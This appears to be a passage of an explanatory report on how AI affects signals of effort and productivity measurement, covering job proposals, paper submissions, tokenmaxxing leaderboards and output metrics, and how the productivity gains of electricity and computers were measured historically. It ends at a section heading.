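### Job applications on Freelancer.com

*Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin and Silbert, 2025) tested this idea on Freelancer.com, where programmers bid for small coding jobs by naming a price and writing a short proposal. Galdin and Silbert had a language model rate how closely each proposal fitted the job, and used click records to see how long the applicant spent on it.

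Before language models came into wide use, employers valued tailored proposals. Making a proposal one standard deviation more tailored helped an applicant as much as bidding $26 less, on jobs where bids ranged from $30 to $250. Employers had good reason to prefer tailored proposals, because they took more effort and applicants who made that effort were more likely to finish the job successfully.

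Afterward, employers paid much less attention to tailoring, and it no longer predicted whether the applicant would complete the job. Among proposals written with the platform's own AI tool, the more tailored ones took less effort.

AI could have changed this market in other ways too, for example by making programmers faster. To isolate the loss of the signal, Galdin and Silbert built a model of the market before language models and simulated what would happen if applicants could no longer signal their ability in writing:

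| | Change when written applications carry no information |
|---|---|
| Hiring of the most able fifth | −19% |
| Hiring of the least able fifth | +14% |
| Average wages | −5% |
| Workers' total gain from the market | −4% |
| Employers' total gain from the market | less than +1% |
| Total gain | −1% |

Able programmers lose out because they tend to charge more, and employers who can't tell who is able choose more on price. The total loss is small because applicants save the time they used to spend writing, and employers pay lower wages to the weaker workers they hire. The large increase in polished writing therefore mainly changes who gets the work in this market.

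The simulation assumes that employers find no replacement for the written proposal. In practice, they might set a short paid test or interview applicants, which would restore some of the information but take time and money. The platform's profiles were little help as a substitute, since visible characteristics such as customer ratings explained only about 3% of the differences in ability that proposals had revealed.

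### More papers, and a weaker link between polish and quality

Scientists also compete for places in journals and at conferences, where reviewers have long treated good writing as a rough sign of careful work. In *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025) studied 2.1 million preprints, papers that authors post online before peer review, from January 2018 to June 2024. They trained a detector on abstracts from before ChatGPT and on an OpenAI model's rewrites of them. They counted an author as having adopted AI from the first paper that showed signs of AI writing, then compared each adopter's output with that of similar authors who had not adopted AI.

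Adopters posted 36% more papers in the repository for physics, mathematics and computer science, 53% more in the one for biology, and 60% more in the one for social science and law. The gains were greatest for researchers who probably had the most trouble with English. Authors with Asian names at Asian institutions posted 43% to 89% more papers, compared with 24% to 46% more for authors with Caucasian names in English-speaking countries. AI probably removed a language barrier for the first group, so part of their increase is likely to be research they would previously have struggled to publish.

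The comparison may overstate the effect, because the detector can identify adopters only when they post a paper. Authors are therefore more likely to be identified as adopters during a productive period. The detector also misses people who edit AI text heavily.

Kusumegi and colleagues measured writing complexity by the length of sentences and words. To assess quality, they checked whether each preprint from 2023 onward had appeared in a peer-reviewed journal or conference by June 2024. More complex writing was associated with a higher chance of publication among papers without signs of AI, but a lower chance among papers with them. The same reversal appeared in reviewers' scores for 7,243 submissions to a 2024 machine-learning conference, so it doesn't depend on using publication as the measure.

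A reviewer who still trusted elaborate prose would therefore tend to favor the weaker AI-assisted papers. Kusumegi and colleagues worry that reviewers will instead rely more on an author's reputation and university. That would hurt the outsiders whom AI has helped to write.

More papers could still mean more knowledge. The study found that adopters cited more books and more recent work, which suggests that AI helped them find research they would otherwise have missed. But *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science* (2026), which examines changes in vocabulary, the range of topics and how papers are organized, finds that the overall effect on research "remains limited". Both studies infer changes in science mainly from papers, so neither can measure how much the additional findings are worth. Kusumegi and colleagues' data also end before models could do much of the research themselves.

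### STOC 2027

By 2026, some researchers faced a different problem because AI could supply results as well as prose. The Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC) is a leading conference in theoretical computer science, a field whose papers consist largely of proofs. In November 2026, the public list for its 2027 edition, *STOC 2027 Submissions*, showed 1,665 submissions, compared with about 800 for each of the two previous editions.

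If submissions double and the conference accepts as many papers as before, the average chance of acceptance will fall by half. It could accept more, but someone would still have to review and read them. The number of submissions alone can't show how much of the increase is due to AI or how many of the new papers are valuable. A correct proof of an important theorem is useful whoever found it, so a doubling in papers could represent far more new knowledge than a doubling in cover letters.

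The conference's program committee is concerned with understanding. In *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* (2026), it writes that AI has made it much easier to produce papers on important problems without understanding them. An author who doesn't understand a proof can't easily explain why it works or how others could build on it, and leaves that work to the reviewers. The committee therefore adopted several experimental rules:

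- Nobody may be an author of more than five submissions.
- Submissions are public and carry the authors' names.
- Each submission needs a video in which an author explains the work.
- Authors and reviewers may both use AI.

In Spence's terms, the video replaces a signal that AI has made easy to produce with one that still takes some people more effort than others. An author who understands a proof needs much less preparation to explain it than one who doesn't. The video is a weaker signal than a live interview because an author can read out an AI-written script. With names made public, a careless paper can now also damage its author's reputation, even if the conference rejects it.

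The limit of five makes authors choose which papers to submit, which moves some of the sorting from reviewers to the people who know the work best. In the example of the ten grants, a limit of one proposal each would leave every researcher's chances unchanged and give reviewers 400 fewer proposals to read. But a limit can also keep out good work, and the most productive groups are the most likely to have a sixth paper worth reading.

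The same pressure exists in hiring, where a long list of publications has helped candidates. The computer scientist Lance Fortnow reports in *How Will We Judge?* (2026) that a group of theory faculty has urged hiring committees to consider at most three of a candidate's works from July 2026 onward, alongside any earlier ones. The group also urged committees to test how well the candidate understands them. A candidate with thirty papers from after the cutoff could still pick the best three, but would get no credit for the rest.

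## What happens when output counts become targets

STOC's cap on submissions and the proposed hiring rule both reduce the reward for volume. By contrast, many technology companies in early 2026 ranked staff by how much they used AI or praised heavy users. Economists had explained decades earlier why rewarding a count can backfire.

### Rewarding one task out of two

In 1991, Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom analyzed jobs that consist of several tasks, only some of which the employer can measure. In one of their examples, teachers whose pay depends on test scores have a reason to neglect curiosity and creative thinking, which the tests don't cover.

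In a simple two-task version, an analyst puts effort x into writing reports and effort y into checking them. The firm can count reports but can't observe checking, so it pays a salary plus a bonus r for each unit of x. The analyst gets some satisfaction, m, from each unit of either kind of work, but effort is tiring, and effort on one task makes the other more tiring. The analyst therefore chooses x and y to maximize

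r·x + m·(x + y) − (½x² + ½y² + k·x·y)

Here k, between 0 and 1, measures how strongly the two tasks compete for the analyst's energy. The solution, as long as y isn't negative, is

x = m ÷ (1 + k) + r ÷ (1 − k²)

y = m ÷ (1 + k) − k·r ÷ (1 − k²)

A higher bonus raises x and lowers y. The table uses m = 6 and k = 0.5. It assumes that the work is worth x·y, because reports that nobody has checked are worthless to this firm's clients:

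| Bonus r | Effort on writing | Effort on checking | Value of the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 4 | 16 |
| 1.5 | 6 | 3 | 18 |
| 3 | 8 | 2 | 16 |
| 6 | 12 | 0 | 0 |

A weak bonus is better than none, but the strongest one triples the amount of writing and leaves it with no value. If the firm must also pay the analyst for the extra effort, the best bonus falls from 1.5 to about 0.9.

The result depends on k. If k were zero, the bonus would not reduce checking. A steel mill can also reward tonnage safely if it can test every batch, because it then measures both quantity and quality. Holmström and Milgrom showed that a fixed salary can be best even when the firm can measure one task accurately. They also suggested giving the measurable tasks to one person and the others to someone else. The firm could then pay writers by the report and checkers a salary.

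### Goodhart's law

In 1975 the British economist Charles Goodhart observed that statistical relationships tend to break down once a government uses them to control the economy. The popular version is that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. *Finding balance in the era of tokenmaxxing* (Conaway, 2026) applies this version to AI use.

An output count can also be a poor measure before anyone makes it a target. Lines of code misrepresented Bill Atkinson's work when he wrote a shorter algorithm, although he was not trying to manipulate the count. Token counts have a similar flaw, because the unit can change. When Anthropic replaced Opus 4.6 with Opus 4.7, which splits text into tokens differently, users paid roughly 15% to 21% more for the same work at unchanged prices per token, according to Jellyfish, a company that sells software for monitoring developers.

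A measure that used to work can stop working once it becomes a target, which is known as Goodhart's law. Suppose 20 of a company's 100 engineers use far more AI tokens than the rest, and 15 of those 20 are unusually productive. A manager looking for productive engineers could sensibly start with the heavy users. The company then publishes a ranking by token use, and 30 more engineers become heavy users by giving agents pointless tasks. If 6 of those 30 are unusually productive, the share of heavy users who are unusually productive falls from 75% to 42%, even though the token counts are as accurate as before.

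A measure that was always poor needs correcting or replacing, but one that worked until people had a reason to raise the number may work again if the company stops rewarding it.

### What agents change

Agents make it easier to inflate a count. Suppose a firm pays $5 for every document an employee files. Writing a pointless one by hand takes half an hour, which is worth $20 to the employee, so nobody does it. Asking an agent for one takes three minutes, which is worth $2. The employee now gains $3 per document, while the firm pays the $5, the agent's tokens and the wages for any time spent reading the result.

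In Holmström and Milgrom's model, tiredness limits the distortion, and even the strongest bonus in the table only triples the amount of writing. An AI agent removes most of that limit. The employee might still check the real reports as carefully as before, but the count would no longer show how many reports are real. Token counts are even easier to inflate, because the employee doesn't have to hand anything in.

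### Tokenmaxxing

"Tokenmaxxing" is the practice of using as many tokens as possible to look productive. An employee at Meta built a leaderboard that covered more than 85,000 colleagues, listed the top 250 and awarded titles such as "Token Legend". Gergely's newsletter, *The Pulse*, reports that Meta's staff used 60.2 trillion tokens in 30 days, which would have cost $900 million at Anthropic's list prices, though Meta probably paid far less. Engineers there said the top-ranked users were producing throwaway work. Meta took the leaderboard down in April 2026, after the press reported on it.

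Employees also inflated their counts to avoid standing out for low numbers. A Microsoft engineer described asking AI questions that the documentation already answered, prototyping features only to throw them away, and using an agent for tasks that were faster by hand. At Salesforce, where a desktop widget showed each engineer a minimum expected spend, some looked up their colleagues' figures and aimed slightly above the average. In both cases, the target made some work slower or more expensive without improving it.

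Rankings may make sense when a company's first problem is that people won't try the tools. Conaway, who works for the software research program DORA, cites its finding that about 30% of developers trust AI output little or not at all. A leaderboard can encourage them to experiment and help managers find people with good methods to teach. But Conaway also cites reports of developers hiding their best prompts from colleagues to stay ahead. Helping a colleague, like the analyst's checking, isn't measured, so strongly rewarding individual usage discourages it.

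One Meta engineer suggested instead that the company may have wanted more usage because records of real work help train its next coding model. If so, some of the apparently wasted tokens were useful to Meta, but token counts were still a poor measure of its engineers' productivity.

By July, the cost had led many companies to stop rewarding high AI usage, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). But cheap Chinese models encourage it, because they let enthusiasts use more tokens for the same money.

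### Amazon's memo

Amazon's employees had also built a ranking, called KiroRank. Amazon closed it on May 29, after the *Financial Times* reported that some employees were running agents on meaningless tasks to climb the ranking. The company told Fortune (2026) that KiroRank had been a trial version used by only some employees, and that Amazon discourages measuring developers' productivity by tokens.

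In October, Slashdot ran the headline *Amazon Finds 'Tokenmaxxing' Lacks Productivity Gains* (2026), which made it sound as if Amazon had tested the practice. Slashdot was passing on a Tom's Hardware story about a memo Amazon had published the day before, *An update from Amazon engineering leadership on the role of the developer* (Terkowitz, 2026).

The memo, which is guidance for software engineers, says nearly the opposite of the headline on this point. Terkowitz, an Amazon vice president, calls counts of tokens and code changes "deeply flawed" and warns that using them as targets could raise costs and make software more complicated. But Terkowitz also writes that these counts "correlate well with the outputs that matter", partly because the teams that have embraced AI most have become more productive. Amazon would rather measure long-term outcomes, but these take time to appear and are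 hard to separate from other influences on the business.

The memo therefore keeps the counts for a narrower purpose. According to *Amazon warns against tokenmaxxing* (Osmonbekov, 2026), it says managers should look at the tenth of their team that uses AI least, to find out why, and the tenth that uses it most, to see whether output has risen to match. It also says engineers who find that AI doesn't help with their work should document this as "a finding, not a failing".

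Neely (2026), in *A finding, not a failing (Amazon)*, points out that an engineer who reports such a finding may land in the bottom tenth for token use, the group managers are watching. An engineer who worries about that can use just enough tokens to get out of the group, as the Microsoft engineer did. The bottom tenth would then include fewer of the engineers Amazon most needs to hear from.

### Ten times the tokens, twice the pull requests

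The best-known figures on what heavy use buys come from Jellyfish. Jellyfish's *Is “tokenmaxxing” cost effective?* (2026) covers 12,000 developers at 200 companies in the first quarter of 2026:

| | Lowest fifth by token spending | Highest fifth |
|---|---|---|
| Token spending in the quarter | $3 | $1,822 |
| Merged pull requests | 11 | 23 |
| Reported cost per merged pull request | $0.28 | $89.32 |

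The highest fifth of developers spent about 600 times as much as the lowest fifth and merged about twice as many pull requests. The figure most people quote, ten times the tokens for twice the output, comes from a comparison of tokens *per pull request*. In a subset of about 7,500 developers, the median developer used about 7 million tokens per pull request and the top tenth used about 69 million. If the top tenth also merged twice as many pull requests, they used about twenty times as many tokens in total. WorkOS's *Nicholas Arcolano on why 10x the tokens buys only 2x the output* (2026), an interview with Jellyfish's head of research, instead gives the tenfold gap as total tokens.

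These data are enough to reject tokens as a stand-in for output, since spending varies several hundred times more than pull requests do. They can't show what would happen if a given developer used more tokens. If the extra $1,819 in spending caused the whole difference, it produced 12 more pull requests at about $152 each. But developers who were already productive may use more of every tool, so the tokens may account for fewer than 12. Heavy users may also take on harder problems, which would make each of their pull requests worth more than the comparison assumes. The count also leaves out prototypes that help a team decide what to build.

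A second Jellyfish analysis, of 324 companies, shows why it is risky to read the relationship as causal. The first 0.7 million tokens per user were associated with almost 11 pull requests per million tokens, and tokens beyond that with less than one per million. Pull requests fell between the third and fourth fifths of users ranked by token use. The extra tokens probably didn't cause that drop, so the people in the two groups probably differed in other ways.

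Jellyfish nevertheless uses the same data to advise companies on how much to spend. It calculates net value per user as

(revenue per pull request − cost per pull request) × number of pull requests

The heaviest use is the most profitable under this formula if a pull request brings in more than about $69, but it loses money if a pull request brings in $15. The approach is sensible, but few companies know how much revenue a single pull request brings in, and the threshold would change if the correlation overstated or understated the effect of token use.

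### Volume as an alarm

A count that makes a poor target can still be useful as a warning sign. In Lyu and colleagues' study of teams that build coding agents, one practitioner advised treating code volume this way. When agents write code faster than developers can read it, teams build up "comprehension debt", meaning code in their own product that nobody on the team understands. A sudden jump in volume may mean this debt is growing. The teams also found that the tests for judging an agent's work can become the standard of correctness merely because they exist, so a high pass rate needs investigating too.

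Shopify renamed its token leaderboard a "usage dashboard" and added a cutoff that stops an employee's access when their spending spikes within a day. Employees can restore access if they meant to spend that much. According to Gergely, the cutoff has caught runaway agents and exposed faults in the company's systems. Shopify's head of engineering also asks the biggest spenders what they are doing, which would make pointless use embarrassing. A measure used to flag unusual spending stays useful longer than one used as a target, because employees gain nothing by triggering the flag.

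### Four alternatives

| Measure | What it captures | How people can game it | Cost of collecting it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finished work still in place after, say, 90 days | Work that passed review and lasted | Split one change into several, or leave bad work alone | Low, but the result comes months later |
| Quality per unit of cost | Waste as well as success | Choose easy tasks, or write for the grader | Moderate to high, because someone has to grade |
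| Outcomes in a staggered rollout | What the tool itself changes | Pick the most flattering outcome afterward | High, because some teams have to wait |
| Revenue or cost per customer served | What customers pay for, or what the firm saves | Cut service, or drop expensive customers | Low, but hard to credit to one team |

The first is the easiest improvement on a raw count. Suppose a team spends $400 on agents that write 50 changes. It accepts 40 and reverses 4 of those within 90 days. The cost is $8 per change written, $10 per change accepted and $11.11 per change retained. Conaway recommends using cost per accepted change together with the rate of rework, which has the same problems of interpretation as code churn. Counting only retained changes may not alter the cost much, since Jellyfish's *The AI Divide Is Growing* puts the increase in reversed code at about 5% to 11% as AI use rises.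 Retention also doesn't show value, because unused code can stay in place for years.

Productivity can be measured as quality relative to the resources used. Imai, İnan and Alikhani (2026), in *From Task Success to Productive Success*, scored sessions in which people worked with AI by the quality of the result and the amount of text exchanged, counting the AI's text at half weight because reading is faster than writing. Among travel plans with the same top rating, this amount ranged from 854 to 60,324 tokens, a factor of about 70. Users' own ratings were a poor guide to these differences. Longer conversations were associated with better research summaries but worse charts, so a company can't set one limit on conversation length for every kind of task.

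Xu and colleagues propose rewarding verified tasks per dollar of computing. Maximizing this ratio can make people stop too early, as the simulated employees in their study did on the hardest software tasks. Suppose an agent solves 48 tasks for $48, and another $30 would solve 10 harder ones. The ratio would fall from 1 task per dollar to 0.74, so an employee rewarded for the ratio would stop. But if each solved task is worth $50, the company would give up $500 to save $30. Rewarding value minus cost avoids this, but requires a dollar value for each task.

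They also propose fines for employees who approve faulty work. An employee has the right incentive to check when the chance of an audit times the fine equals the damage from the fault. If a fault costs $1,000 and the company audits one item in ten, the fine would have to be $10,000, which few employees would accept. Auditing half the items would lower the fine to $2,000 but require five times as many audits.

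A staggered rollout deals with Amazon's complaint that outcomes are hard to isolate. Suppose a company has 40 support teams and gives a new agent to 20 of them, chosen at random, three months before the rest. Customer problems solved per week rise from 50 to 60 in the first group and from 50 to 54 in the second. The agent's effect is 10 − 4, or 6 problems a week. The company should choose the outcome before it starts, and it needs enough teams to tell the effect from chance. Teams that are waiting may use AI privately, which would make the effect look smaller than it is. Where nobody will work without AI, as in METR's second trial, a company can still stagger the next tool or a larger token budget.

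Revenue and cost per customer served are closest to what the business is for, but the definition of "served" matters. Suppose a firm spends $10 on each of 1,000 customers, who each contact it once about one problem. An agent cuts the cost of a contact to $7, but 300 customers have to contact the firm a second time because the first answer was wrong. Cost per contact falls by 30%, but cost per customer falls by only 9%, to $9.10, and that figure leaves out the time those 300 customers spent on the second contact.

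## How the productivity effects of electricity and computers were measured

Economists have studied the productivity effects of electricity and computers with growth accounting, Robert Solow's method of calculating total factor productivity (TFP) growth as the output growth left over after subtracting the contributions of capital and labor. They use this method because they can't run a controlled experiment on a whole economy, as a company can by giving a new tool to half its teams and comparing them with the rest. Both technologies spread for years before productivity rose much.

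### Growth accounting

Oliner and Sichel (2000), in *The Resurgence of Growth in the Late 1990s*, used a more detailed version of Solow's equation:

output growth = Σ(share of each type of capital × its growth) + labor's share × (growth in hours + growth in labor quality) + TFP growth

The shares add up to one, and labor quality reflects changes in the mix of workers. For American businesses outside farming, the equation gives these figures for 1996–99:

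| | Percentage points per year |
|---|---|
| Information technology (IT) capital | 1.08 |
| Other capital | 0.76 |
| Hours worked | 1.51 |
| Labor quality | 0.31 |
| TFP | 1.25 |
| Output growth (differs from the sum by rounding) | 4.90 |

So capital and labor each account for about 1.8 points, and TFP accounts for the rest. Subtracting the growth in hours from both sides gives an equation for labor productivity, which rises when workers have more capital per hour, when labor quality improves, or when TFP grows. Hours grew by about 2.2% a year in this period, so output per hour grew by about 2.7%.

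Growth accounting assumes that every type of capital earns the same rate of return after depreciation and similar costs. If firms bought computers and left them in their boxes, the method would still attribute some growth to them, and TFP would be lower by the same amount. Growth accounting therefore can't show on its own that a technology is useful.

### Why the first electric motors did little for factories

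In 1990 the economic historian Paul David compared computers with the dynamo, the machine that generates electricity. He argued that factories gained little from electricity until they had been rebuilt around it, which took about forty years.

*From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) describes how factories were powered before electricity. A steam engine or water wheel turned long iron or steel shafts under the ceiling, and leather belts carried the power down to the machines. The machines had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts, whatever order the work required. All the shafts turned all day even if only a few machines were in use, and a breakdown could stop the whole factory.

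American manufacturers probably first drove machinery with electricity in 1883. At first they replaced the steam engine with a large motor and kept the shafts and belts. From the 1890s many used "group drive", in which each motor turned a short shaft for one group of machines. Each machine got its own motor only with "unit drive", which became common in the 1920s.

Group drive typically cut coal use by 20% to 25%, but fuel made up at most about 3% of production costs, so it reduced those costs by less than 1%. Unit drive offered much larger gains because manufacturers could arrange machines in the order of the work, move materials with overhead cranes and put up lighter buildings, since the roof no longer had to carry shafts. In 1901 the engineer F. B. Crocker reported that electric driving often raised output by 20% to 30% with the same floor space, machinery and workers.

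Motors spread at a fairly steady pace, but productivity did not grow steadily:

| | Electric share of factory power, end of period | Output per hour | Output per unit of capital |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1899–1909 | 25% (from under 5%) | +14% | −15% |
| 1909–1919 | just over 50% | +12% | −18% |
| 1919–1929 | 78% | +72% | +52% |

*General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* (David and Wright, 1999) reports that total factor productivity in manufacturing grew by more than 5% a year between 1919 and 1929, after about three decades of growth below 1% a year. Growth sped up in 13 of 14 major industry groups, so the cause must have affected most of manufacturing.

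David and Wright think the delay occurred mainly because manufacturers already had serviceable factories. Suppose an old mill makes a roll of cloth for $9 in running costs, and a new electric mill makes it for $7 plus $3 toward the cost of the building. A firm with a sound old mill should keep using it, because $9 is less than $10. But if an old-style building would also cost $3 per roll, a firm that needs a new mill should build an electric one, because each roll would cost $10 instead of $12. Electric power also became much cheaper after about 1914, as regional utilities built large power stations, and favorable investment conditions in the 1920s encouraged firms to build new factories.

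The labor market also changed. Mass immigration from Europe ended, and by the 1920s industrial wages were 50% to 70% higher, relative to other prices, than a decade earlier. David and Wright argue that employers became more selective in hiring and kept workers longer, which also raised productivity. National totals combine these effects with those of electricity, so they can't show how much each contributed.

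### Comparing one factory with another

Evidence on individual factories is scarce because the original census records were destroyed. *Gains from factory electrification* (Damron, 2025) used reports that North Carolina's labor department collected from manufacturers between 1905 and 1926. Over that period, the share of the state's cotton mills using electricity rose from 5% to 83%.

Electrified mills had 12% higher TFP than other mills. But better managers may have adopted electricity sooner, so Damron also compared the change in productivity at mills that electrified with the change at mills that did not. TFP rose by 9% and output per worker by 10%. Added machinery and power explained little of the gain, and Damron found no increase in night shifts or in the quality of the cloth. By elimination, this suggests that the gain came from a better layout. Mills that used only electricity were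 also much more productive than mills that combined it with steam or water. That comparison is weaker evidence, because it doesn't follow the same mills over time and fully electric mills may have been better in other ways.

A 9% gain is too small to explain the productivity growth of the 1920s by itself. The electric share of factory power rose by about 28 percentage points in that decade. If every newly electrified factory had gained 9%, manufacturing TFP would have risen by about 2.5% (0.28 × 9%), but it rose by 76%. Growth-accounting studies that Damron cites credit electricity with a quarter to a half of the growth, and even a quarter would be about 15%. If those studies are right, most of electricity's contribution must have come from factories that already had motors and then reorganized, or from industries that gained much more than cotton mills did.

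Fiszbein, Lafortune and colleagues (2020), in *Powering Up Productivity*, challenge David's account of the delay. They studied industries in large American cities from 1890 to 1940. Electricity was cheap near hydroelectric plants, and it mattered most to industries that used a lot of power. They therefore measured how much more productivity grew in these industries than in others, and compared this difference in counties within 70 kilometers of a hydroelectric plant with the difference elsewhere.

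Fiszbein and colleagues found that, near hydroelectric plants, industries that used a lot of power were already pulling ahead in productivity by 1900 and changed their equipment and workforce within about ten years. When the researchers ignored location, they found the same long delay as earlier studies. Their results suggest that reorganizing a factory didn't have to take decades, and that national productivity rose slowly partly because few places had cheap electricity. Damron likewise found that factories within 30 kilometers of a hydroelectric plant were more likely to electrify, as were factories owned by corporations, probably because they could raise money more easily.

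### The Solow paradox and the revival after 1995

In 1987 Solow wrote that one could "see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics". American productivity growth had slowed in the 1970s and had not recovered, although companies were spending heavily on computers.

Oliner and Sichel concluded in 1994 that there was no productivity paradox, because computers were still a small part of the economy's capital. In the first half of the 1990s, the quality-adjusted stock of computer hardware grew by about 17.5% a year. But hardware earned only 1.4% of business income, so it added about a quarter of a percentage point to annual output growth (0.014 × 17.5).

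No one observes what computers earn, so Oliner and Sichel estimated it from the cost of owning them. To be worth buying, a personal computer in 1997 had to earn a normal return of 4% of its value, plus about 30% to cover depreciation and 34% to cover the fall in computer prices. For a $1,000 computer, that came to about $680 for the year. In the late 1990s, hardware's share of income rose to 1.8% and the stock of hardware grew by 36% a year, so its contribution to output growth more than doubled.

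Labor productivity growth rose from 1.61% a year in 1991–95 to 2.66% in 1996–99. Oliner and Sichel divided the increase as follows:

| Source of faster growth | Percentage points per year |
|---|---|
| More IT capital per hour, in all industries | 0.46 |
| Higher TFP growth in making computers and the chips inside them | 0.26 |
| Higher TFP growth in making other chips | 0.11 |
| Higher TFP growth in other industries | 0.32 |
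| Other capital per hour | 0.04 |
| Labor quality | −0.13 |
| Total (differs from the sum by rounding) | 1.05 |

The top row is the gain from using IT, and the second row is the gain from making computers. Together they account for about two-thirds of the acceleration. Oliner and Sichel used prices to estimate TFP growth in chip and computer making. If chips become much cheaper while the cost of labor and materials stays the same, chip makers must be producing more from each unit of input, or they would go out of business. The estimate therefore depends on quality-adjusted price indexes like the hedonic index for computers.

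Falling prices connect the two gains. As chip makers became more efficient, TFP rose in their own industry, and their cheaper products led other firms to buy more IT. *U.S. Economic Growth in the Information Age*, published by Issues in Science and Technology, reports a growing consensus that these price declines were the key to the surge.

Economists disagreed about how much computers added to growth. Dale Jorgenson and Kevin Stiroh estimated that computer hardware added 0.36 points a year to output growth in 1996–98, about twice as much as in 1974–95. Oliner and Sichel estimated 0.58 points for the same three years. Most of the difference arises because Jorgenson and Stiroh counted the services of homes and household durables as output, which made business computers a smaller share of the total, and assumed that new equipment becomes productive only after a delay.

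Robert Gordon at first attributed the entire lasting improvement in productivity growth to computer makers and much of the rest to a business-cycle boom. With revised data, his estimate of the lasting improvement rose to about 0.5 percentage points, of which computer making explained only 0.3. Some of the remainder could have come from the use of computers.

Oliner and Sichel also checked whether internet commerce could explain much of the revival. They used a high estimate of online sales in 1999, $135 billion, and assumed that selling online cut costs by 10%. The implied saving was $15 billion, or 0.2% of business output. Spread over four years, this added less than 0.1 percentage points to annual growth.

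### Unrecorded investment and the productivity J-curve

Michael Kiley, another economist at the Federal Reserve, estimated in 1999 that computers had reduced growth since the mid-1970s, including by 0.27 percentage points a year between 1985 and 1998. He assumed that installing computers disrupted a firm's work so much that the losses exceeded what existing computers produced. Oliner and Sichel thought he overstated these losses, because computers need support and training long after installation.

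*The Productivity J-Curve* (Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson, 2018) treats much of the early loss as an investment. Companies that adopt a major new technology also redesign jobs and train staff, which creates lasting assets that national accounts mostly leave out. Measured TFP is therefore too low while firms build these assets and too high once the assets start to raise sales.

Suppose a firm spends $100 a year on labor and equipment and sells $100 of goods. In year 2, employees spend a tenth of their time developing better working methods, so sales fall to $90. The new methods are worth $10 and add $2 a year to sales from year 3:

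| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | $100 | $90 | $102 |
| Unrecorded investment | $0 | $10 | $0 |
| Recorded inputs | $100 | $100 | $100 |
| Unrecorded input from the new methods | $0 | $0 | $2 |
| Measured TFP (sales ÷ recorded inputs) | 1.00 | 0.90 | 1.02 |
| TFP with everything counted | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Measured TFP falls by 10% and then rises by 13%, so its plot over time looks roughly like a J. If the new methods are counted first as output and later as an input, TFP doesn't change.

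But year 2 would look the same if the new methods were worthless. Sales would still be $90, and the failure would become visible only in year 3, when sales returned to $100 instead of rising to $102. Weak productivity during heavy spending is therefore consistent with the J-curve but is not evidence for it.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues used stock prices to get an earlier answer. If an extra dollar of computer equipment goes with $3 of extra market value, investors presumably think the firm also owns $2 of assets that its accounts don't show. This estimate requires investors to be right and the firm to face competition, since a company's shares can also be valuable because it has few rivals.

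Brynjolfsson and colleagues report in a later version of the study that TFP, adjusted for hidden assets from research, software and hardware, was 11.3% above the official level at the end of 2004 and 15.9% above it at the end of 2017. Most of the difference came from software. Adjusted TFP rose about 4% relative to official TFP over those 13 years, so the official figures understated TFP growth by about 0.3 percentage points a year.

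AI's effect on measured productivity was still small but growing. Brookings points out that the same accounting problem applies to generative AI, since companies usually record the cost of building prompt libraries and evaluation systems as an ordinary expense. Korinek and McKelvey also think slow adoption is part of the reason AI has barely shown up in productivity statistics.

### Could mismeasurement explain the slowdown after 2004?

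The revival lasted from 1995 to 2004. Labor productivity in American business grew by about 3¼% a year in that period, and growth then slowed by more than 1¾ percentage points, according to *Does the United States Have a Productivity Slowdown or a Measurement Problem?* (Byrne, Fernald and Reinsdorf, 2016). If the earlier pace had continued with the same hours of work, business output in 2015 would have been $3 trillion, or 24%, larger. Smartphones and free online services spread during the slowdown, so some economists suspected that the missing output had been produced but not counted in the statistics.

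Mismeasurement can explain a productivity slowdown only if it gets worse, and the same is true of the errors that the Boskin Commission estimated. Byrne and colleagues therefore estimated the errors before and after 2004.

They found that official statistics understated the fall in prices of computers and communications equipment, and by somewhat more after 2004. But by then the United States was making much less of this equipment. If the equipment makes up 2% of output and its price falls 10 percentage points a year faster than recorded, measured output growth is about 0.2 points too low. If the error later rises to 15 points but the share falls to 1%, measured growth is only 0.15 points too low. The real data showed a similar pattern, so correcting the prices raised measured growth more before 2004 than after and made the slowdown in labor productivity slightly larger.

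Byrne and colleagues also adjusted for unrecorded investment, internet access, online shopping, globalization and fracking. With all the adjustments, the labor productivity slowdown was still slightly larger than in the official data. The slowdown in TFP, about 1¼ points, shrank only modestly. Corrections for equipment and software have less effect on TFP because they raise both output and the capital that firms use.

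A shift toward services, whose output is hard to measure, did not cause the slowdown either. Holding each industry's weight at its 1987 level changed TFP growth by only a few hundredths of a percentage point. TFP growth slowed in about two-thirds of industries, with especially large slowdowns in wholesale and retail trade and other industries whose output is relatively easy to measure.

The remaining candidate was free services such as Google searches and Facebook. Byrne and colleagues accept that people value these services but point out that users mainly give up their own time for them. They compare the benefit to that of watching television or playing soccer with one's children, which statisticians don't count as business output. The consumer surplus that GDP-B measures is the same kind of benefit. These benefits would be too small to make up for the slower growth in business productivity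 even if statisticians counted them.

Chad Syverson, who also worked on the J-curve, tested four predictions that should hold if free digital services accounted for the missing output. Countries that used these services more should have had larger slowdowns, and the consumer surplus from the services should have been close to the trillions of dollars in missing output. The technology industry would have had to grow far faster than official figures showed. Workers would also have earned wages for making things that consumers got free, so labor income should have risen relative to measured output. The evidence did not support any of these predictions. NBER's *Is the US Productivity Slowdown a Mirage?* (2016), a summary of his paper, concludes that errors in measuring digital goods and services can't account for the slowdown.

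Byrne and colleagues think it more likely that the gains from IT had temporarily run out. By the mid-2000s, for example, companies had already used computers to cut inventories and waste between factory and shop. Further gains might require another round of reorganization, perhaps in health care or education.

### Adoption was visible long before the gains

By 1909 electric motors were known to supply a quarter of factory power, but that figure was little help in predicting what would happen in the 1920s. Later figures for installed horsepower were also hard to interpret, because machines with their own motors often needed five to seven times as much total motor capacity as machines that shared one. Each motor had to handle its machine's peak load, so manufacturers installed much more horsepower without necessarily using more power.

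The stock of computer hardware grew by about 31% a year in 1974–90, almost as fast as in the late 1990s, but it contributed less than half as much to growth, mainly because hardware was still a smaller share of the economy. A fast-growing technology can add little to national output for many years because it starts small, even if every firm that buys it benefits.

Comparisons between individual factories or places can detect gains sooner than national figures can. Productivity was rising near hydroelectric plants two decades before the national surge. Such comparisons can also show whether a technology raises productivity at all. Electricity and computers are well-known cases partly because they succeeded, but a widely adopted technology that never raised productivity would have the same early history of rapid adoption, heavy spending and flat productivity.

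## What productivity statistics show about AI

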